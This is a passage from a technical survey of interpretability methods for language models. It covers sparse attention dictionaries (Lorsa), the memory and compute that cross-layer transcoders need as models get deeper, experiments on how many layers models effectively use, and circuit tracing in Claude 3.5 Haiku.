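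Kamath and colleagues label these heads by their role on one prompt and expect them to do other things elsewhere. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for inspecting a head's behaviour over the full range of text, which helps check such labels. Other recent methods look for what a head matches without using a dictionary of features. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) identify low-dimensional signals that components write at a token and that attention heads read. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. Some of these parts encode the kind of binding between items that Ameisen and colleagues considered as an alternative explanation of the multiple-choice case.

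### Sparse replacements for attention layers

He and colleagues instead replace the attention layer itself. Their low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) has thousands of small heads, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Head $h$ has a strength at position $i$, and the layer's output adds up the $K$ heads with the largest strengths:

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h\,\big(w_v^h \cdot x_j\big), \qquad \hat o_i = \sum_{h \in \mathrm{TopK}} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

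The terms of the first sum show which earlier tokens made the head active. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat o_i$ and the output of the original attention layer, as with a transcoder for an MLP.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 32 |
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
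| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original → Lorsa | 2.25M → 18M | 64M → 512M |

Lorsa heads aren't fully independent. Reducing the size of the queries and keys hurt performance considerably, so He and colleagues kept them at full size and made 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share each set. Heads that share a set have the same attention pattern, although they don't always seem to have related functions.

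Automatic scoring rated Lorsa heads about as easy to interpret as SAE features, with 6 wins, 3 losses and 15 ties in 24 layer-by-layer comparisons on Pythia. It is less clear how much of the original computation they capture. Their errors correlate in both size and direction with those of SAEs trained on the same attention layer, which suggests that both methods miss some of the same content. Most Lorsa heads also never activate. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) suggests a partial explanation. Attention outputs vary mostly within a subspace of the residual stream, and heads may go unused because training starts from random directions chosen without regard to that subspace. Starting inside the subspace sharply reduced the number of unused heads and improved reconstruction.

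For example, on the prompt "36+62=" in Llama 3.1 8B, six Lorsa heads move the two numbers to the last position, three for each. For the first number, one head is active if the number is between 27 and 43, another if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and a third if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Ablating one head would therefore remove only part of the information about the number.

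He, Wang and colleagues tried to find chains of Lorsa heads that influence each other's queries or keys, but failed. In the conference version of their paper (2026), they report an early success in making a whole toy transformer sparse, which revealed clean circuits that apply to all inputs.

### Complete replacement models

OpenMOSS, the group at Fudan University that developed Lorsa, has combined it with transcoders into what it calls complete replacement models. In outline, each layer becomes

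$$\hat x_{l+1} = \hat x_l + \mathrm{Lorsa}_l(\hat x_l) + \mathrm{TC}_l\big(\hat x_l + \mathrm{Lorsa}_l(\hat x_l)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{TC}_l$ is the transcoder prediction for that layer's MLP. As Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced, the feature-browsing platform Neuronpedia can now build graphs from these models for Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists Lorsa dictionaries with about 16,000 heads per layer, 64 of them active per token.

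The graphs have a separate type of node for attention. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with the standard Dallas prompt, on which the model must get from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Each step between positions can now appear as its own node, and selecting the node lists the query features, key features and pairs that contributed most to its attention. A CLT graph would show the same step as an edge, without showing what produced the attention.

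Lin and colleagues give no figure for how closely the complete replacement model matches Qwen3-1.7B. This matters more than it would with transcoders alone, because the complete model replaces 56 blocks instead of 28 and the attention dictionaries add their own errors. Kamath and colleagues decided against replacing attention in Haiku because errors accumulate. If the graphs add the errors back, the useful figure is the share of influence that passes through features.

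*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the number of candidates by training the model further to make its attention patterns sparse. To account for 90% of the attribution, graphs of the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than graphs of ordinary GPT-2. These averages come from only ten graphs on simple tasks, and the graphs explain the retrained model, which may not route information in the same way as the original.

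### Attention features that span layers

None of these replacements has attention features that span several layers. Lorsa treats each layer separately. The multitoken transcoders described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread give each feature its own mixture of attention patterns, but the patterns all come from the heads of one layer. An operation that heads in layers 10 and 11 perform together would therefore still appear twice, or not appear clearly in either layer. He and colleagues think a cross-layer version of Lorsa might be feasible.

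Such a version would be harder to design than a CLT, whose features need only the stream at their own position. An attention feature needs a pattern, and the information that determines the pattern may arrive between the layers the feature covers. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a feature that reads layer 1 can't find the right key, because the earlier heads have not yet marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. The feature would have to start after that write, which would keep the two steps separate. But if a feature could compute a new pattern at each layer it covers, it might merge the two steps and hide the handoff between the heads.

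## What cross-layer transcoders cost as networks get deeper

The number of decoder vectors in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grows with the square of the model's depth, which is the main reason researchers have mostly trained per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for larger models. CLTs already need a lot of computing resources for MLPs alone, and adding attention features that span layers would require more.

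### Counting the decoders

A CLT feature that reads layer $\ell$ needs a decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. In a model with $L$ layers, a first-layer feature has $L$ decoder vectors and a last-layer feature has one. If all the decoder vectors that lead from one given layer to another form a block, the number of blocks is

$$L + (L-1) + \cdots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

| Layers | Decoder blocks, PLTs | Decoder blocks, CLT | Average decoder vectors per CLT feature | Decoder blocks, CLT with a five-layer window |
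|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 171 | 9.5 | 80 |
| 26 | 26 | 351 | 13.5 | 120 |
| 36 | 36 | 666 | 18.5 | 170 |
| 62 | 62 | 1,953 | 31.5 | 300 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 50.5 | 490 |
| 126 | 126 | 8,001 | 63.5 | 620 |

Going from 18 to 100 layers multiplies the depth by 5.6 and the number of blocks by about 30. Each block also grows, because deeper models usually have wider residual streams.

The CLT that Draye and colleagues trained for the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B has 65,536 features per layer. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so each encoder or decoder block has 134 million parameters. With 16 encoder blocks and 136 decoder blocks, the CLT has about 20 billion parameters, compared with 4.3 billion for PLTs with the same number of features and 1.2 billion for the model itself.

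Training takes several times more memory than storing these parameters. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the parameters can be 16-bit numbers, but the optimiser's running averages usually have to be 32-bit to keep training stable. With two averages per parameter, training takes 10 bytes per parameter, or about 200 GB for this CLT. An H100, the Nvidia processor that most of these projects use, has 80 GB of memory.

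### Compute, storage and network traffic

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the training time of cross-layer transcoders for two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, training 2 million features on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100. For the 9-billion-parameter model, training 5 million features on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 hours. With eight H100s, training would take about 26 hours for the smaller model and 20 days for the larger one.

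Depth explains only a small part of this 18-fold difference. The larger model has 42 layers instead of 26, which gives each feature 1.6 times as many decoder vectors. Its residual stream is also 1.6 times as wide, and its training run uses 2.5 times as many features and three times as many tokens. A 100-layer model with the same width, tokens and features per layer as the 9-billion-parameter run would need 5.6 times as much compute, or roughly 21,500 H100 hours.

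Real runs can take much longer, because the estimates assume that the processors reach half of their peak speed. That assumption gives about 20 H100 hours for the CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, but Draye and colleagues needed 17.6 hours on eight H100s, or about 141 H100 hours.

Training also needs the input and output of every MLP for every token. Lindsey and colleagues put this at more than 130 TB for 1 billion tokens of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Draye and colleagues report reducing the stored activations for their 300 million tokens from about 20 TB to 4 TB by rounding each number to 8 bits and compressing the result. The rounding introduces an error of 12.5%, which is large for training data. Lindsey and colleagues' estimate implies 39 TB for 300 million tokens, so the 20 TB figure may already be for a smaller number format.

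The alternative to storing activations is to compute them during training. Zhuo and colleagues trained on activations from the 36-layer Qwen3-8B for 3.2 billion tokens, which would have filled about 1.9 petabytes. They kept activations for 163,840 token positions in a buffer, drew random batches from it and refilled it. It is unclear whether mixing tokens from many texts in this way is essential. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs trained on unshuffled tokens were significantly worse, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found that not shuffling made training less stable but had little effect on the final result.

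Large CLTs also need fast connections between processors. In the usual arrangement, each processor holds some of the features and computes their part of the prediction, and the processors then add up these parts over the network. The sum covers one layer's output per token for a PLT, but the outputs of all $L$ layers for a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues calculate that each processor therefore sends $L$ times as much data as with a PLT, while doing the same amount of arithmetic.

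### Whether fewer features make up for the cost

Ameisen and colleagues argue that CLTs nonetheless use training compute at least as efficiently as PLTs, because they need far fewer features to reach the same quality. With equal training compute, their CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others.

The required saving can be calculated. A PLT feature has one encoder and one decoder vector. A CLT feature has one encoder vector and on average $(L+1)/2$ decoder vectors, so it costs

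$$\frac{1 + (L+1)/2}{2} = \frac{L+3}{4}$$

times as much. For 18 layers, a CLT breaks even if it needs about a fifth as many features as PLTs. For 100 layers, it would have to manage with about one in 26.

Lindsey and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on the 12-layer GPT-2 small, giving the PLTs four times as many features so that the parameter counts were nearly equal. The CLTs generally had better replacement scores at a given sparsity, though the PLTs weren't dramatically worse. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B.

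These results come from models with 12 to 18 layers, and it is unclear whether they extend to much deeper ones. A CLT saves features by merging copies, so it breaks even only if the average feature would otherwise need a copy in about a quarter of the layers. In a 100-layer model, CLTs remain competitive if features persist for a quarter of the depth, but not if they persist for five layers regardless of depth. Balcells and colleagues' matching of GPT-2 features suggested short spans, while the decoder lengths in the 18-layer crosscoder suggested long ones.

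### Decoding only the active features

Most of the decoder arithmetic is wasted, because nearly every feature has a strength of zero on any given token. A sparse kernel is a routine that adds up only the decoder vectors of the active features. By Zhuo and colleagues' formulas, this takes about 56 times fewer operations per training step for their CLT, which has 1.18 million features and 360 active per token. Nearly all the remaining arithmetic is in the encoder, which still has to check every feature.

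The measured speedup was much smaller, at 2.9 times. A step on 128 GPUs took 0.36 seconds instead of 1.03. Most of the reduction came from dividing the decoder so that each GPU holds a slice of the output dimensions for all features. The GPUs then exchange short lists of active features instead of whole predictions. This change alone cut the step to 0.55 seconds. At the measured speeds, the full training run would take about 39 hours instead of 111. Once the arithmetic takes little time, reading weights from memory and sending data between GPUs evidently take up most of the step.

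McDougall and colleagues found that sparse kernels make compute grow roughly in proportion to depth, but memory still grows with the square of depth because the kernels don't reduce the number of parameters. The team therefore had to spread the decoder weights over many devices. The kernels also help only when few features are active. With 32 features per stream dimension, Draye and colleagues found that sparse decoding becomes faster below about 100 active features, which their CLT reached about a third of the way through training. Until then, their library uses ordinary decoding.

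Skipping inactive features could also change what the dictionary learns. The usual training method for JumpReLU features sends a gradient to some features just below their threshold, which helps set the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues thought dropping this gradient might be harmless but hadn't tried it.

### Sharing decoder weights

Another way to save memory is to give each feature fewer decoder weights of its own. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that one linear map per pair of layers, shared by all features, might capture most of the benefit. Each feature would have a single decoder vector, which the map would convert to the coordinates of the later layer. In a 100-layer model with 32 features per stream dimension, this would reduce the number of decoder weights about 20-fold.

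With a shared map, features could no longer change independently. Much of the change in direction between layers is common to the whole stream, which favours sharing. But in the 18-layer crosscoder, some features kept their direction while others drifted quickly, and a shared map can't fully represent both if their directions overlap. It would also have difficulty stopping one feature at layer 20 while a similar one continues to layer 60.

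A low-rank decoder would instead build each feature's decoder vectors from a few directions, mixed in different proportions at each layer. Lindsey and colleagues tested a version close to the extreme case, in which a feature writes along the same direction at every layer and only its scale and offset vary. It did no better than their other design, the incremental CLT, which predicts

$$\hat m_\ell = D_\ell \sum_{k \le \ell} z_k$$

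In an incremental CLT, feature 500 of layer 3 and feature 500 of layer 9 have the same decoder vector at layer 12. It has as many parameters as PLTs with the same number of features, but it ties together features that may be unrelated. In GPT-2 small, it performed about as well as PLTs of equal size. Adding a skip connection made it comparable to a full CLT of equal size. Lindsey and colleagues had not yet worked out why.

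Adding skip connections to ordinary PLTs lowered reconstruction error but did not clearly improve replacement scores on GPT-2 small, perhaps because the skip connections also pass on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, they helped somewhat, but less than a CLT did.

### Covering fewer layers

A window limits how far each feature can write. If features write to their own layer and the next $w-1$, the number of decoder blocks is

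$$Lw - \frac{w(w-1)}{2}$$

A window of five layers in a 100-layer model gives 490 blocks, about a tenth of the full number. With the window size fixed, the number of blocks grows in proportion to depth. A window could also prevent some of the skipped steps discussed earlier.

However, an amplification chain through 20 layers would need at least four features instead of one, which brings back some of the repetition that CLTs remove. No window size had an especially good trade-off in the crosscoder experiments, and Lindsey and colleagues list restricted layer ranges for CLTs as an open question.

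A more drastic option is to train the CLT on only some of the model's layers. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a CLT for two neighbouring layers of a chess-playing transformer, a choice made partly because compute was limited. Such a CLT can't provide a replacement for the whole model, so a trace ends at the edge of the layers it covers.

Researchers can also shorten training by starting from dictionaries they already have. McDougall and colleagues initialised their multi-layer dictionaries with features from single-layer ones. Whenever they chose a feature, they excluded the feature in each later layer whose encoder vector had the largest dot product with the chosen feature's decoder vector. This avoids filling the dictionary with copies of one feature, but it can miss a copy whose direction has changed.

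### One sparsity budget for all layers

The number of training runs matters as much as the compute each one uses. With a JumpReLU CLT, researchers control the number of active features only indirectly, through a penalty, and may have to train several times to reach the number they want. TopK avoids these repeated runs by keeping a fixed number of features in each layer, even though some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others.

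Cross-Layer TopK, the method of Zhuo and colleagues, fixes the total and lets the layers compete for it. For each token, it gives every feature the score

$$s_i^\ell = \max(u_i^\ell, 0)\; \|d_i^\ell\|$$

where $u_i^\ell$ is the match between the feature's encoder vector and the stream, and $d_i^\ell$ is all its decoder vectors joined into one. It then keeps the 360 highest scores across all 36 layers. For example, if layer 1 has scores of 5, 4 and 1 and layer 2 has scores of 3 and 2, a budget of one feature per layer keeps 5 and 3, while a shared budget of two keeps 5 and 4.

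The score is biased toward early features because they have more decoder vectors. If all decoder vectors have length 1, a first-layer feature scores six times as high as a last-layer feature with the same match. This may be one reason so many features are active in the early layers.

Sharing the feature budget across layers lowered the unexplained variance by only about half a point on average, compared with using ten features per layer. The reduction was 1.3 to 1.6 points in layers 15 to 19, the hardest to reconstruct, but unexplained variance rose by up to 2.2 points in the last nine layers. JumpReLU left 41% of its features dead, compared with 3% for Cross-Layer TopK, and never reached the target sparsity.

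Zhuo and colleagues also tried sharing the budget among all the tokens in a batch. This left 27.0% of the variance unexplained in training but 29.0% in use, when no batch is available and fixed thresholds replace the competition between features for the budget. They estimated each feature's threshold from batches in which the feature was active, so the thresholds were too high and suppressed rare features most.

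Fixing the number of active features is useful less for the small gain in accuracy than because it removes the need to tune a sparsity penalty and makes sparse decoding simple. Doubling the number of features lowers the unexplained variance by only about 11% of its value. If that trend continued far beyond the tested range of 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. Zhuo and colleagues say that the resources required kept them from training larger CLTs.

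### Which models have public dictionaries

The table lists open CLTs with a documented model and size. Some sources count features per layer and others count the total, so the listed sizes aren't always comparable.

| Model | Layers | Decoder blocks | Listed features | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 136 | 524K | *circuit-tracer* |
| Gemma 3 270M | 18 | 171 | 256K, 512K | McDougall and colleagues |
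| GPT-OSS 20B | 24 | 300 | 131K | *circuit-tracer* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 351 | 426K, 2.5M | *circuit-tracer* |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 351 | 256K, 512K | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 666 | 1.18M in total | Zhuo and colleagues |

Hansen also links to a set of CLTs from the company BluelightAI for Qwen 3 models, but does not give their sizes. Draye and colleagues released their training library, CLT-Forge, in March 2026 and demonstrated it on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They list open CLTs for larger models as future work.

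Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, a suite of tools for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs and PLTs for every layer of every model, but CLTs for only the two smallest.

The deepest model with a documented public cross-layer transcoder (CLT) appears to be Qwen3-8B, with 36 layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku may be deeper, but Anthropic hasn't published its depth. The deepest model with a complete public set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) appears to be Gemma 3 27B, with 62 layers. A CLT for that model would need 1,953 decoder blocks, and one for the 93-layer Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 4,371.

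## How many sequential steps deep models take

A 93-layer model could take 93 steps in sequence, but published attribution graphs show much shorter chains. In the CLT graph for the capital-city analogy, the average path passed through only 1.3 features. The model may take few steps, the dictionary may miss some, or researchers may have published mostly prompts that need few. Experiments that skip, swap or read the original model's layers help distinguish between these explanations because they don't use a dictionary.

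### Measuring effective depth

Effective depth is the number of layers whose results later layers need. If layers 41 to 80 of an 80-layer model all read what the first 40 wrote but don't use each other's output, the effective depth is 40. Effective depth is only an upper limit on the number of sequential steps, because several layers can share one step. A model with an effective depth of 40 might take 30 steps or five.

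Skipping a layer is the most direct test. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran each prompt normally and then again with one layer bypassed. For every later layer $l$, they measured how much its contribution to the residual stream changed:

$$\frac{\|F_l(\bar x_l) - F_l(x_l)\|_2}{\|F_l(x_l)\|_2}$$

Here $F_l(x)$ is everything that layer $l$ adds to the stream $x$, and $\bar x_l$ is the stream in the run with the skip. A value of 0 means layer $l$ wrote exactly what it wrote without the skip. If layer $l$ wrote nothing, the value would be 1. They kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts, so a layer that matters only occasionally would still count.

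This measure tends to overstate the number of steps because it also detects dependence that isn't a new step. A layer that only amplifies an earlier layer's feature will write less when the earlier layer is skipped, and a backup head will write more.

Swapping two neighbouring layers tests whether their order matters. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, swapped and deleted layers in eight models, which kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Models with more layers were more robust. This is weak evidence against long chains of steps, because a chain with steps at layers 10, 20 and 30 keeps its order when any two neighbouring layers are swapped.

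From these and other experiments, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of inference. Early layers combine tokens into words and phrases (detokenization). The next layers build features of the task and the things the text mentions (feature engineering). In the second half, the model turns these features into candidate next tokens (prediction ensembling), and the last layer removes features that would add noise to the prediction (residual sharpening).

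A lens reads the model's prediction before the last layer. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to an intermediate stream vector, as if no layers remained. The tuned lens first applies the trained map that Lawson and colleagues used to correct for drift, $A_l x_l + b_l$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l x_l + b_l)\big)$$

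The logit lens can miss an answer that the residual stream already encodes in a different direction from the one used at the final layer. Such misses are likely in early layers if the whole stream rotates with depth. The tuned lens corrects for this, but it is trained to match the model's final output, so it may also predict an answer that the model hasn't computed yet.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In Pythia-6.9B, more than three quarters of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, and the model later changed about 80% of these guesses. Punctuation and words such as "the" settled in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. But a token that settles late didn't necessarily need more sequential steps, since the model may only have been choosing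 between close alternatives.

### The second half of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using ten school maths problems from the GSM8K test set. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers wrote. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, but changed the model's output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers therefore do useful work, but mostly independently of one another, as in the ensemble view of residual networks.

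In a variant, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half made hardly any difference, apart from a few at the very top. Logit lens predictions also start moving quickly towards the final prediction at about the middle of the model. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the current token and doesn't compute intermediate results for later use.

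They also removed one layer's output from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread further. This resembles the handoff cut but applies to whole layers. Only a few pairs of layers depended strongly on each other, and these pairs were not always close together. Some links ran between tokens, as in an induction circuit.

To find out what extra layers do, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the separately trained 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. The larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers. But the maps were trained to minimise error over the whole residual stream, and a few new steps that use a small part of it would hardly affect that error.

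*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the skipping test to protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences, and finds the same pattern. Even in a model with 35 million parameters, later layers have weak effects on the rest of the computation. In a model with 15 billion parameters, skipping a large part of the second half of the layers changes little.

### Harder problems and reasoning models

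If models computed step by step, problems with more steps should use later layers. Csordás and colleagues summarised this in a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

A model that relied equally on layers 10 and 30 would score 20. The score didn't rise with difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of hops on MQuAKE, a set of questions that require chaining several facts. These results come from 20 problems at each difficulty level and 20 questions at each number of hops.

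Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes and to the reasoning versions that DeepSeek made from them, which write out long chains of thought. One of their measures is the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream it is added to. A negative value means the layer erases existing content, and a positive value means the layer strengthens it. They define effective depth as the layer where the average similarity changes from negative to positive. The table gives this layer for everyday sentence completion (HellaSwag), school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (AIME 2024), in that order.

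| Size | Layers | Base model | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 / 16 / 16 | 17 / 16 / 17 |
| 7B | 28 | 16 / 11 / 16 | 16 / 16 / 16 |
| 14B | 48 | 27 / 30 / 30 | 26 / 30 / 30 |
| 32B | 64 | 43 / 46 / 46 | 42 / 42 / 46 |

Reasoning training made almost no difference. Hu and colleagues infer that these models improve by writing more text rather than by computing more deeply for each token. They also find that task difficulty has no effect, although the two largest sizes switch three or four layers later on competition maths than on sentence completion. That could be noise, since the chat version of the 32B model switched at layers 43, 46 and 43.

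The measure is rather indirect, because a change of sign shows what layers do to existing content but not whether later layers need the result. Hu and colleagues' two logit-lens measures put the boundary later, at layers 57 to 61 of the 32B base model instead of 43 to 46. One of them put it at layer 1 for a 1.5B reasoning model on school maths. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are unstable.

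Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that averaging over many answer tokens and defining difficulty loosely had hidden a real effect. They gave models short family stories, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and asked how two of the people were related. Stories had 2 to 10 relations, and every answer was a single token.

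With the logit lens, some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, began to give correct answers several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also did badly on the task, so they may not have been working through the relations. Curth and colleagues then changed one relation in a story and restored the original vector at one token and layer, to find the layer after which the model no longer needed the information at that token. In longer stories, the information generally moved away from the changed word at earlier layers.

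Training on the task made the effect clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either changing all the weights or only adding a LoRA to the attention blocks. Both groups used more layers to combine information when stories were longer. The fully retrained models also reached correct answers later for harder stories, but they lost their general language ability and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 relations. Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on maths used more layers for later steps, but a fine-tuned Llama mostly didn't. Transformers can therefore learn to use more depth for longer problems, though ordinary pretraining seems to encourage it only weakly.

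The number of hops can also overstate how many sequential steps a problem needs. Family relations can be combined in any grouping, so a model could merge ten relations in pairs into five, then three, two and one. That takes four rounds instead of nine, and a test for depth that grows in proportion to hops could miss this computation.

### Questions that chain several facts

Facts are harder to regroup, because a model normally has to know which state a city is in before it can look up the state's capital. The state in this example is called the bridge entity. Language models often fail at questions that chain facts this way if they can't write out their reasoning, even when they know every fact involved. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on questions from MQuAKE. Among the questions for which the model got every single fact right, it correctly answered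 59% of those that chain two facts and 41% of those that chain three or four.

Liu and colleagues then checked the order in which the entities appear inside the model. They used Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden vector into another prompt so that the model generates a description of it. The table shows the average earliest layer at which Patchscopes revealed each entity, for questions the model answered correctly.

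| Entity and where it was read | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bridge entity, at the subject's last token | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Final answer, at the question's last token | 10.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

For two-hop questions, the bridge appears well before the answer, as expected. For four-hop questions, the answer appears first. Liu and colleagues suggest that early MLPs recall many entities related to the question at once and later attention layers select among them, which would take few sequential steps however many hops the question has. But an entity can be readable without the model using it. Early readings are also noisy, although the order stayed the same when Liu and colleagues filtered out suspicious ones.

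The best evidence that depth can limit an answer comes from experiments, cited by Liu and colleagues, in which copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one improved performance on multi-hop questions. The copied state contains nothing the model hadn't already computed, so the improvement probably comes from having more layers left for the second lookup after the bridge entity has formed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites related findings that higher layers often fail to use a bridge entity that the model has retrieved correctly.

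Extra room for sequential computation doesn't guarantee a longer chain of detectable intermediate results. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies CODI, a model that replaces written reasoning with six hidden vectors. On arithmetic problems with three hops, CODI formed both intermediate results. On problems with four or more hops, lenses and trained probes detected no step-by-step sequence, only a result close to the final one, which the model then combined with the last input. CODI may still compute the missing results in a form that these tools can't read.

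### Chains traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses a CLT to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a range of prompts. The best-known is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The main chain in the graph runs from a group of Dallas features through a group of Texas features to a group of "say Austin" features. A second branch leads from "capital" to "say a capital" and joins the chain at "say Austin". Completing the prompt therefore takes two reasoning steps, from the city to its state and from the state to its capital.

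Lindsey and colleagues tested the chain by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal strengths. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to give answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This last test is the most convincing, since changing the state wouldn't affect a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. The graph also contains direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

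In the other well-known case, Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote a rhyming second line ending in "rabbit". The graph shows that at the line break, before Haiku starts the second line, features for the sound of "it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". These later activate "say rabbit" features at the end of the line. This chain also has three groups of features, but it extends over several words of output.

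Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model end its line with "habit". The same kind of steering at any other token had no effect on the last word. Lindsey and colleagues also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 random poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may have lacked the right feature.

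Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Why the traced chains are short

A shallow model explains only part of the gap. In Llama 3.1 70B, the skipping experiments suggest that long chains should end around layer 40, with later layers working mostly in parallel. The Haiku graphs are consistent with this, because earlier tokens usually matter only in the early layers. But 40 layers could fit far more than two or three steps. Some of the dependence among those layers must come from amplification and self-repair, and no published measurement seems to separate these effects from new steps.

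CLTs probably remove some steps as well. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in Lange and colleagues' CLT graphs came from layers 0 and 1. In Llama and Qwen models, by contrast, layers depend on each other through much of the first half of the network. This comparison is only suggestive because the models differ. The Texas features show that a CLT can keep an intermediate step. The direct links from Dallas to Austin could be a real shortcut or a sign of partial depth collapse.

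Paths can also be short without a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Mao and colleagues traced the 36-layer Qwen3-8B with per-layer transcoders, which can't skip layers. The main path for deciding what to do with a stored memory ran through layers 14, 18 and 35, and the path for extracting a fact ran through layers 22, 28, 34 and 35. But they kept only features that recurred across many prompts and followed only the strongest edge at each step, which would leave out weaker or more variable intermediate steps.

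Selection probably also skews published graphs toward short chains, because dictionaries are more likely to lack some feature of a long chain than of a short one. Long chains would then be common among the three quarters of prompts that gave no satisfying insight, even if the model computed them correctly. The evidence suggests that pretrained models take fewer steps than they have layers, but more than the two or three shown in published graphs.

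Curth and colleagues' fully retrained models would make a good test case, because they use more layers for longer stories. Graphs for all the stories, including those where tracing failed, should grow longer with the number of relations. If successful CLT graphs stayed short while per-layer graphs grew, the CLT would be losing steps. If tracing failed mainly on the longer stories, selecting only successful traces would explain much of why the graphs are short. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.

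## Methods that do not replace each layer's output

Transcoders and crosscoders learn a new description of what each layer holds or writes, which causes many of the problems described so far. The description has reconstruction errors and can omit steps that the model takes, and the size of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grows with the square of the model's depth. Some researchers avoid learning such a description by splitting the model's weights into parts, training models whose weights are simple enough to read, or interpreting a state by its effect on the last layer.

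### Splitting the weights into components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a trained network as one long vector $\theta^*$ with $N$ entries. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for components that add up to this vector and are each as long as it is:

$$\theta^* \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c, \qquad P_c \in \mathbb{R}^N$$

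Many splits satisfy this equation, so the objective has to select a useful one. APD looks for the components that give the shortest description of the network's behaviour per data point, averaged over the training data. In practice, this favours simple components, with few in use on any one input. APD uses gradient-based attribution to estimate which components are in use, so its estimates can be wrong near thresholds.

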